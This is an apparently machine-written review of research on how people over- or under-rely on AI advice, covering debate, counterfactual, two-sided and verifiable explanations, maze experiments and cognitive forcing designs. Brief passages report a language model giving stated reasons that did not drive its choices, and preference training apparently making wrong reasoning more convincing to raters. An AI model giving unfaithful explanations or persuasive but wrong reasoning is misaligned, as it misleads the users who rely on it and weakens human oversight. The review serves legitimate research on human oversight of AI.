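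Participants also wrote down how they had decided. In 42% of the comments on two-sided explanations, they said they had weighed which argument was stronger. In another 27%, both arguments had supported the same answer, so participants adopted it. For instance, one false claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but even according to the argument meant to support it, there was more than one.

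Such mistakes helped people recognize false statements, because the model's arguments for them contradicted themselves. In one example, the model argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14. A newer model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but its arguments for true statements might also be better, so the 2023 results don't show whether the design would now work better or worse.

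### Debate with newer models

Directly repeating the experiment with current models would settle that, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for judging AI output, still lists arguments for and against a claim as future work. The closest recent evidence comes from research on debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Unlike in the study by Si and colleagues, the debaters reply to each other over several rounds, so one can rebut the other's false arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people could also question either debater.

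*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, and covered little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for the statement the researchers assigned it and answered questions. Accuracy in that condition did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

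The gain looks smaller compared with chance. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and tossing a coin would give about 46. People in the debate condition also started ten points lower than those with a single model, so they had more room to improve. They finished only nine points higher than that group, a difference that could be due to luck in groups of this size.

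The comparison also favors debate more than everyday use would. The lone model defended the false statement half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant is usually meant to give the right answer and mostly does. Carro and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that people can pick out the truth from two opposing arguments by a strong model. But a designer has to choose between showing people those arguments and showing them the model's honest best answer, and the study did not test which would help them more.

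### Showing what would flip the output

Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested counterfactual explanations on the stroke task with seven therapists and ten laypeople. Participants watched a video and rated the patient's movement, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. In one condition, the interface explained the AI's rating with a feature-importance chart, which showed the three joint measurements that had influenced the rating most and compared the patient's affected side with her healthy one. The other condition added counterfactuals in words. For example, the rating would drop from 2 (full) to 0 (limited) if the shoulder figure fell to 0.65 and the elbow figure to 0.19.

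Each participant made eight assessments in each condition, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on five of them. Lee and Chew report that adding counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That number is actually the net increase in right decisions, 29 out of all 136, and it combines changes that must be separated to assess reliance. The published counts are enough to calculate each one.

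| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings accepted | 11 fewer out of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer out of 50 (−56 points) |
| Right ratings accepted | 6 fewer out of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer out of 30 (−13 points) |
| Agreement gap | +3 points | +43 points |

The therapists became more sceptical of everything, which helped only because the AI was usually wrong. The laypeople seem to have become far better at telling good ratings from bad.

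An improvement of 43 points from a few added sentences would be extraordinary, and another result in the same paper makes it doubtful. Lee and Chew also measured how accurate people's ratings were before and after they saw the AI's, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Where the AI was wrong, its advice lowered laypeople's scores by 18 points with the chart alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals. If counterfactuals had led them to reject so many more wrong ratings, the second drop should have been far smaller. Most likely, laypeople in the counterfactual condition disagreed with the AI more often even before they saw its advice. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals probably helped, but much less than the counts suggest.

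Participants rated the system with the chart alone as more useful, less effortful and less frustrating than the version with counterfactuals, and were keener to use it in practice. They rated their trust in it at 74 out of 100, compared with 45 for the counterfactual version. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better, since the AI was right in only three of eight cases. Still, when participants were asked to choose between the versions, eight chose each and one was neutral. Counterfactuals also made each decision take 18 seconds longer on average, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, and almost any extra paragraph might have the same effect.

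Counterfactuals can also make people rely on an AI more. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people shown counterfactuals with a range of values that would change the output relied on the AI significantly more than a control group did. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect, and the effect of ranges disappeared when the interface hid key features of the case.

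Lee and Chew's software found its counterfactuals by searching for inputs that changed the model's output, so they were at least true of that model. Nothing guarantees this when a chatbot states in words why it rejected an option. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tested such reasons by asking a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose among several candidates and explain why it had ruled one out. In one case, the model said that a film's profile didn't mention the director's death. The researchers added the missing fact and asked again. They found no support for the idea that this changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. A user who relied on such a reason to understand how the model decides would be misled.

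### A second answer without an argument

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied second opinions given without reasons. Crowd workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20. Some also saw an answer collected beforehand from another worker, or "peer". Lu and colleagues had grouped the peers by how often they agreed with the AI (about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time).

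In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions lowered overreliance and raised underreliance at all three levels of agreement. With the peers who agreed most, people accepted wrong advice 12 points less often and right advice 6 points less often, so the agreement gap grew by about 6 points. Accuracy did not improve, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and the losses from rejecting right advice outweighed the gains from rejecting wrong advice. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In two of its four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than in the group without them.

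Peers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it on 18% of the reviews it got right and 40% of those it got wrong. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the reviews, it was still right in 57% of these disagreements, so a participant with no view of her own should still have followed it. When peers who seldom agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the AI was right 74% of the time. That is almost exactly its usual rate, so their disagreement gave almost no information about whether the AI was right. Yet participants followed the AI less after either kind of peer disagreed with it, even on reviews where it was right. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a rough gauge of the AI's quality instead of going back to the review, and they suggest giving the reasons behind a second opinion.

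In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues also made the second opinion optional, and only about a third of the people who could request one ever did. They matched each of these people with someone of similar background who had no such option. Among those who consulted the peers who agreed most with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and underreliance was not significantly higher. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it comes from only 31 pairs. Matching people on traits such as age and education also can't rule out that those who ask for a second opinion are already more inclined to doubt the AI. Across everyone who had the option, whether or not they used it, underreliance still rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

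### The case against the AI's answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations are a form of persuasion. They give reasons for the recommended answer and against the others, but never explain why another answer might be right. This helps explain why two-sided explanations reduced overreliance among the fact-checkers, while contrastive explanations did not reduce it in the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues.

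When a person has the right answer and the AI disagrees, a contrastive explanation built on her answer gives her reasons to abandon it, whereas a two-sided explanation includes an argument for keeping it. If she has no answer yet, the two-sided explanation still helps, because one of the two arguments about a true/false claim must support the correct answer. In the exercise study, there was no guarantee that either the AI's answer or the predicted foil was correct.

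The studies also differed in whether participants saw the AI's verdict, which may matter as much. Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's suggestion, while the two-sided explanations came without an overall verdict. Participants who read only Wikipedia passages also saw no verdict, and on the claims the model got wrong they did almost as well as those who read two-sided explanations (54% against 56%). Much of the protection may therefore have come from leaving out the verdict rather than from including the opposing argument.

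*Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides a way to tell these apart, because its participants saw the AI's recommendation and, in some conditions, an explanation of why it might be wrong. When the system showed these counter-explanations only at times of high user trust, overreliance at those times fell by 10–23% and decisions became 8–20% more accurate. An argument against the AI can evidently help even when people also see its recommendation. Showing a counter-explanation every time worked less well, and in one task setting it left high-trust users worse off than showing none. People may stop reading objections that appear with every recommendation.

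### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller would usually leave out the recommendation. In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the user proposes a hypothesis and the system provides the evidence for and against it. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. Of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights the three likely enough to consider. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. The tool still influences her through the shortlist, which would be a serious problem if it left out the right diagnosis.

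Miller bases the proposal on research finding that experts tend to form a hunch quickly and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A system that gives its recommendation first interrupts this process and makes the user more likely to fix on that recommendation.

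*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) turned the proposal into a working system by using a statistical measure called the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence, if it is false) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other lesions do. Bleeding is then four times as likely if the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, which gives it a weight of 2 on a scale where each doubling adds one point. A sign half as common in these carcinomas as in other lesions would have a weight of −1. The interface can show the doctor these separate weights and leave the overall judgment to her.

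In two experiments, people who used this kind of system made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong AI output than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, though underreliance increased slightly. Participants also paid more attention to the evidence and less to their own background knowledge, which helps only when the evidence is better than what they know. As in the fact-checking study, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, but here accuracy also improved.

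*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) identifies two comparisons that this work lacked. The work had no group without AI, so it could not show whether the evidence was better than no help. It also had no group that got both the evidence and a recommendation, so it could not show whether any benefit came from providing the evidence or from withholding the recommendation.

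Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design will probably take more mental effort to use than a recommendation. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore the options. These conditions fit a difficult diagnosis much better than most questions people ask a chatbot.

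## Lowering the effort of checking an answer

Miller's design requires more thought from users than a plain recommendation does. If people accept wrong answers because checking takes too much time and mental effort, designers can instead try to make checking quicker and easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people may accept AI advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth the effort, and they tested this theory with mazes. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on biases, such as fixing on the first answer one sees or trusting any answer that comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people often override automated suggestions. For example, people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and they correct a virtual assistant that misunderstands a request.

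### Accepting, checking or doing the task alone

The theory assumes that a person who receives advice can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. The benefit of each option depends on how likely it is to produce the right answer and how much that answer is worth. People weigh this benefit against the time and effort each option takes, often without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems best. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance only if it changes this comparison, usually by making the answer easier to check.

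Vasconcelos and colleagues state the theory in words, but a simple formula captures it:

value of an option = chance of ending up right × reward − effort

Suppose Dana has to find the exit from a maze, and an AI that is right 80% of the time suggests one. A right answer is worth 10 points to her. Accepting the suggestion takes no effort, so it is worth 8 points on average. Solving the maze herself always works, but the effort takes away 1 point if the maze is easy and 6 if it is hard.

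The AI may also show her the path it took. She loses half a point for following a path highlighted on the maze and 2 points for following one written out as "left, up, right". In the 20% of cases where the path is invalid, she still has to solve the maze.

| Option | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Solve the maze alone | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
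| Check a highlighted path | 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 9.3 | 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.3 |
| Check a written path | 10 − 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 | 10 − 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 |

On the easy maze, Dana checks the AI's path if it highlights one and solves the maze herself if it doesn't. She catches the AI's mistakes either way, so the explanation doesn't change her overreliance. On the hard maze, solving takes so much effort that without an explanation she accepts every answer, including the wrong ones. A highlighted path makes checking slightly better than accepting, and her overreliance falls from 100% to zero. A written path takes too much effort to follow, so she still accepts every answer.

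A larger reward can have the same effect as an easier check. If a right answer were worth 50 points, accepting the AI's answer on the hard maze would be worth 40 points and solving it alone would be worth 44, so Dana would stop accepting blindly even without an explanation. Designers can also make accepting an answer take more effort, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing functions.

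Subtracting the value of accepting from the value of checking shows when checking is the better of the two:

*c* < (1 − *q*) × (*B* − *d*)

Here *c* is the effort of checking, *q* the chance that the AI is right, *B* the reward and *d* the effort of doing the task alone. On the hard maze, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 4, so Dana should check only if checking takes less than 0.8 points of effort. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the limit would be 0.08 points, and even checking the highlighted path would take too much effort. More accurate AI systems therefore need much easier checks. Without easier checks, people may accept a larger share of the AI's wrong answers, though there will be fewer of them.

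### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 American crowd workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Any path the AI showed was valid if its answer was right and went through a wall if its answer was wrong.

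Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. They saw the AI make at least one mistake during practice. They got no feedback in the main part of the experiment.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Overreliance, or value in study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or answer only | Lower with a highlighted path on hard mazes, no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
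| 2 | 340, including 170 from study 1 | Written or highlighted path | Higher with a written path on medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from studies 1 and 2 | Five designs on hard mazes | 0% when the path changed colour at the wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.50 or $0.01 per right answer | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people gave up for an explanation | More for highlighted paths than written ones, and more on medium mazes than easy ones |

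The published effect sizes are easy to misread. On hard mazes, the difference between seeing only the answer and seeing a highlighted path is 1.74. This can't be in percentage points, because the range of uncertainty around another estimate from the same kind of model reaches 154. The answer is in an earlier workshop paper by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, which analyses the same comparison with a logistic model and gets nearly the same number, 1.68. The estimates are therefore almost certainly differences in log-odds:

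log-odds = ln [ share accepted / (1 − share accepted) ]

A difference of 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path. The workshop figures imply that a typical participant accepted about 67% of wrong answers on hard mazes without an explanation and about 27% with a highlighted path.

On easy mazes, the same conversion gives overreliance of about 0.3% even without an explanation. The researchers kept only easy mazes that all six of their test solvers got right, so there was almost no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. For medium mazes, which the workshop appendix seems to label "hard", the conversion gives about 20% without a highlighted path and 9% with one. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an eightfold reduction in the odds of overreliance, so they don't show that highlighted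 paths fail to help on medium mazes.

Highlighted paths probably improved people's judgement on hard mazes, rather than just making them more suspicious. The paper does not report how often people accepted right advice, but it does report that their accuracy rose. Only a fifth of the AI's answers were wrong, so a 40-point drop in accepting wrong answers could raise accuracy by about 8 points. A 10-point drop in accepting right answers would have cancelled that gain. If the converted figures are roughly correct, the agreement gap must have grown by about 30 points or more.

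Written paths were no better than no explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written paths as with highlighted ones, on both medium and hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-path group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, so differences between the participants might explain some of this gap. Still, the result fits the theory, since both kinds of path contained the same information and differed mainly in how hard they were to follow.

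The third study tested how far overreliance could fall. For 16 people, the highlighting stopped where the AI's path hit a wall. For another 15, the path continued in blue after the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true share who would sometimes accept a wrong answer could still be almost one in five. The statistical model's estimate of the effect, 41.7, is not a reliable measure of its size, because log-odds have no finite value at 0%.

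The blue marking also showed people where the suggested path broke the rules, besides making the path easier to check. A system that could detect this would have no reason to recommend the exit. The 0% result therefore shows that people reject an answer when the interface makes it nearly obvious that the answer is wrong. A deployed system could add such a marking only if a separate program could test its answers, and then it could often withhold the bad ones.

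In the fourth study, each participant solved some mazes for a larger bonus and some for a smaller one. The larger bonus reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, which would lower an overreliance rate of 50% to 28%. This supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the stakes. It also limits what we can infer from experiments that pay a flat fee, because the same participants might check more carefully if they had something to lose from a mistake.

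### What people would pay for an explanation

The fifth study tried to measure how much pay participants would give up to make the task easier with an explanation. They chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The offer for the explained maze started at 50 credits and was supposed to fall whenever they took it and rise whenever they refused.

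In an ordinary linear model, people gave up an estimated 25 credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes, but only about 7 for a written one. They gave up about 10 for a highlighted path on easy mazes. Since 100 credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes and five cents on easy ones, a highlighted path was worth about 2.5 cents on a medium maze and half a cent on an easy one.

The published formula for adjusting the offer has a flaw. If someone took the explanation every time, the offer would fall to 25 credits, rise to 37.5 and settle near 33, when it should keep falling. If the experiment used this formula, it underestimated how much the keenest participants valued explanations. The ranking of the explanations should still hold, because the same rule applied to all of them.

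This study supports the premise that people see mental effort as a drawback. It doesn't show that participants used the explanations to check answers, since a person might pay for a highlighted path because it is reassuring.

### A check that is sure to find the mistake

In all these experiments, checking took little effort, and it was certain to expose a mistake because anyone who followed the path to a wrong exit would come to a wall. Checking most explanations doesn't guarantee that a person will find the mistake. In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, the explanation of a wrong suggestion could consist entirely of true sentences, so a participant could check each one and still accept bad advice.

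The formula for checking can include this difference. Let *r* be the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer. Checking is then better than accepting only if

*c* < *r* × (1 − *q*) × (*B* − *d*)

In the maze experiments, *r* was close to 1. If *r* were one half, Dana's limit on the hard maze would drop from 0.8 points to 0.4, and the highlighted path would no longer be worth following. Even if checking took no effort and everyone checked every answer, they would miss half of the mistakes, so overreliance would still be 50%.

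Real users also don't know *r*. A user who overestimates it may check a wrong answer, find no error and become more confident in the answer than if they hadn't checked it.

Another reason to doubt that the maze results carry over to chatbots is that Vasconcelos and colleagues saw no sign of a large effect when they first tried to test their theory on text. In two preregistered studies, participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. The researchers stopped both studies early as a result, and they did not publish the figures.

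Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy. In the two studies, 7 of 17 and 17 of 57 participants who had the longer passages without highlighting described skimming, scanning or searching for the answer. The explanation is plausible, and the researchers deserve credit for disclosing the abandoned studies. But the published support for the theory comes from mazes, after studies using a task much closer to what people use chatbots for had failed to support it.

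They explain other researchers' disappointing results in a similar way. They suggest that people in the study by Bansal and colleagues could tell so easily whether a review was positive that explanations had little to add, while the explanations for law-school admission questions were too hard to follow. Either could be true, but a theory that can attribute a missing effect to an easy task or to a difficult explanation is hard to refute unless researchers measure both kinds of effort beforehand. They could do this with the credit choices from the fifth maze study.

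In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos notes that few existing techniques produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do. She adds that "maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough, and may not be necessary. If a separate program drew a valid path through a maze after the AI had picked an exit, the path would not show how the AI chose the exit, but it would prove that the exit was right.

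The argument uses a comparison with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once. An AI can help most with tasks of this kind, because it does the searching and the person only has to check the result.

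Few tasks in the research literature have explanations that make the AI's answer easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led it to do so. The highlighted phrases are in the review and praise the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the AI is wrong, and a user can discover this only by reading the rest. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a passage from a trusted source, the highlighted text is enough to confirm the answer.

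The two explanations look alike and are quick to read, but only one highlights enough to show that the answer is right.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments and classified each explanation by whether it let people verify the AI's answer. They then asked whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone.

| | People with AI beat both | Same, but no clear benefit from the explanation | People with AI did not beat both |
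|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three results in the middle column, people with the AI also beat both when they saw its answers and confidence scores without an explanation. The five successes include the maze task and two question-answering tasks.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, and they give no measure of verifiability that another researcher could apply without knowing the outcome. The successful studies also differed from the others in ways other than their explanations. And the table covers overall accuracy, so it cannot show how much wrong advice people accepted.

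The theory makes predictions that researchers could test. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit would prove only that the exit is reachable. To judge the answer, the user would need to see the shortest path to each exit, and would still have to trust that the AI had found the shortest ones. Many everyday questions have this form, such as which medication or exercise is best for someone.

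Checking also requires knowledge. A person can check a path only if she knows that walls are barriers. The students in the study by Palod and colleagues faced exam problems chosen to be too hard for them. They may have lacked the knowledge needed to check the answers, and if so, a clearer layout would not have helped much. For some questions, nobody can verify the answer when it matters. Whether a borrower will repay a loan depends partly on later events, so no explanation can prove a prediction right on the day the bank decides.

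An AI may give the right answer with a bad explanation, and a user who notices the flaw in the explanation may reject the answer. This could not happen in the mazes, where only wrong answers came with invalid paths. In other tasks, easier checking could increase underreliance while it reduces overreliance.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Fok and Weld question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, her choice is sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge her choice by whether she could have expected the AI to do better than her, and they recommend that researchers use this standard or drop the term "appropriate reliance".

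When the hard mazes come without an explanation, accepting every answer is worth twice as much to Dana as solving them, yet the standard measure gives her an overreliance of 100%. A high figure may simply mean that checking takes too much effort, so it does not prove that a user is lazy or biased.

Counting accepted mistakes is still useful, because the person who saves effort by not checking is often not the one harmed by the mistake. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis unchecked saves a few minutes, but the patient bears most of the risk. The patient has much more to gain from a correct diagnosis, so much more checking would be worthwhile from the patient's point of view. The count reveals this risk even when each user is behaving reasonably.

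Clinicians may prefer other ways of saving effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians said they had no time to examine explanations of predictions about individual patients. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Clinicians can use such evidence to judge how far to trust the tool in general, but not to identify which predictions are wrong.

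### Easy to read or easy to check

Suppose a chatbot calculates the cost of a hotel stay. It could write, "Your three nights come to €416 including tax." Or it could write that three nights at €110 come to €330, that 20% tax adds €66, and that the total is €416. The first answer is easier to read but gives no sign of a mistake, while the second lets a reader see that €330 and €66 make €396, not €416.

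*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) distinguishes between the parts of checking a scientific paper that readers can do by skimming and the parts that require working through the argument's logic. A summary may speed up the skimming without making the harder part easier. The paper also points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Writing out the steps can therefore save effort overall, even though it makes the text longer.

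Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether more readable reasoning makes mistakes easier to catch, and cited the maze experiments as a reason to think it might. They took answers from three small language models and had another model rewrite the reasoning in numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language, without changing the final answers. Raters then judged whether each answer was correct.

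The researchers scored the reasoning by how accurately raters judged four groups of answers. They split the answers into right and wrong, then split each set by whether a rater had judged the answer correctly without seeing any reasoning. All four groups counted equally, so a rater who accepted every answer would score 50%, however often the model was right.

On school arithmetic problems, all three kinds of rewriting lowered the score for all three models. Simplifying the language lowered it the most, by about 6 to 8 points. A likely reason is that the instructions for simplifying also included removing redundancy, which may have removed some details that exposed errors. On harder mathematics and on factual questions, the effects were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

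Adding evidence that the original reasoning did not contain worked better than changing the style. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed, which raised the score by about 2 to 8 points. This comparison did not reliably help with factual questions, but marking the claims that a stronger model had judged false or unverifiable raised the score on those questions by about 3 to 9 points.

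Nearly all the raters in this study were language models, which don't get bored or skip problems to save time. The results therefore show how well different texts help a reader who checks for mistakes to find them, but not how many people would check. In a small test, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 81% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The students could work out many of the answers alone, so the test provides little evidence about people who depend on the explanation.

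The study also found some evidence that training can make bad reasoning more convincing. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues examined wrong arithmetic answers that raters had accepted without seeing the reasoning. When raters saw one model's reasoning, they rejected 72% of these answers before the model's preference training but only 60% after it. However, the trained model also solved more problems, so its remaining mistakes may have been on harder problems, where errors would be more difficult to catch however the reasoning was written.

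Readability sometimes helps people check an answer. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which clearer formats helped people find errors. A layout that keeps every step and puts it where the reader expects it can make an answer easier to both read and check, much as a highlighted path was easier to read and check than a written one.

An explanation that saves people time may not help them check an answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, participants judged claims much faster with a one-sided explanation than with Wikipedia passages, but there is no sign that the explanation made them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

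Pictures can persuade readers, as fluent text can. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. A diagram of a knowledge graph can look like proof even if the relevant connection is missing or wrong.

People may also check an answer against their own first guess, which is unreliable. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these were in line with their own initial errors. Comparing the two numbers took almost no effort, but it couldn't reveal a mistake that the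 expert and the AI shared.

### Whether easier checking is enough

*To Believe or Not To Believe* found few user studies comparing how different forms of supporting information affect people's judgements of AI answers. Without such comparisons, it's hard to tell how much the maze result depended on checking being easy and how much on the explanations being certain to expose errors. An experiment could vary the two separately, for example by giving some wrong answers valid-looking paths.

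Whether people check an AI's answers may also depend on whether others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who could see whether others checked and tended to copy them. In the simulations most prone to overreliance, the effort of checking was one of the two strongest influences on how much users overrelied. But when a poor AI helped with hard tasks and users copied one another, making checks easier did not reduce the harm from overreliance. Showing users that others were checking led nearly everyone to check. Because the simulated users followed simple rules, the study offers only a hypothesis about real workplaces, which is that people may not use an easy check if they don't see colleagues using it.

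## Designs that demand effort instead of saving it

Users who accept an AI's advice out of habit, without considering whether checking it is worth the effort, may skip even the easiest check. Some researchers have therefore built interfaces that make people think before they can accept an answer.

The case for demanding effort comes from dual-process theory, the psychological theory that people think in two ways. Fast, automatic thinking relies on rules of thumb and handles most daily decisions well. Slow, deliberate thinking takes effort, and people seldom start it without a reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that users rarely think deliberately about each recommendation and its explanation. Instead, they form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can make that view more favourable.

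Doctors already use interruptions to counter such habits. A checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out one alternative makes them pause as they decide. According to research that Buçinca and colleagues cite, these interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases does.

### Forced pauses in a nutrition task

Participants in the 2021 experiment looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the second-largest source, which contained few. For a plate of chicken, beans and rice, for example, it might overlook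 the rice and suggest replacing the beans.

Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and a one-sided explanation, in some cases with the AI's confidence. The rest used one of three forcing designs. They answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image, or clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people, most of whom tried two different interfaces. In each block of twelve scored questions, three came with wrong advice.

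The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove. The shares of right advice accepted are estimates from the published accuracy figures.

| | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | about 72% | about 67% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 64% | 48% |
| Agreement gap | about 8 points | about 19 points |
| Accuracy on all meals | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to make an effort significantly reduced overreliance, and they seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so rejecting slightly more of its good advice offset most of the gain from rejecting bad advice.

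Bad advice still lowered accuracy, even with a forcing design. On the meals the AI got wrong, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who saw an explanation at once and 27% for those with a forcing design. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The improvement is also less clear for the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement. There, people accepted 30% of wrong suggestions with an immediate explanation and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. The agreement gap, calculated as before, was about 16 points with an immediate explanation and 15 with forcing. Participants may have noticed the overlooked rice more often without getting better at the rest of the task.

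The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to answering first.

### Who benefited and who objected

The average ratings barely support Buçinca and colleagues' claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs under which they did best. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust at 3.91 with an immediate explanation and 3.72 with forcing, and their wish to use the system often at 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, though participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. If the claim is right, designers face an unpleasant choice, because users may abandon the interfaces that protect them.

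The stronger claim, that people disliked a design because it made them think, rests on correlations. People who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong, and people who found the task harder spotted more of its errors. But naturally wary people would produce the first pattern with any interface, because they would trust the AI less and reject more of its advice. The correlations therefore can't show that the claim is true.

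A better-supported finding concerns the personality trait "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median.

| | Wrong advice accepted, immediate explanation | Wrong advice accepted, forcing | Estimated change in agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who enjoy thinking more | 77% | 57% | +16 points |
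| People who enjoy thinking less | 50% | 37% | +6 points |

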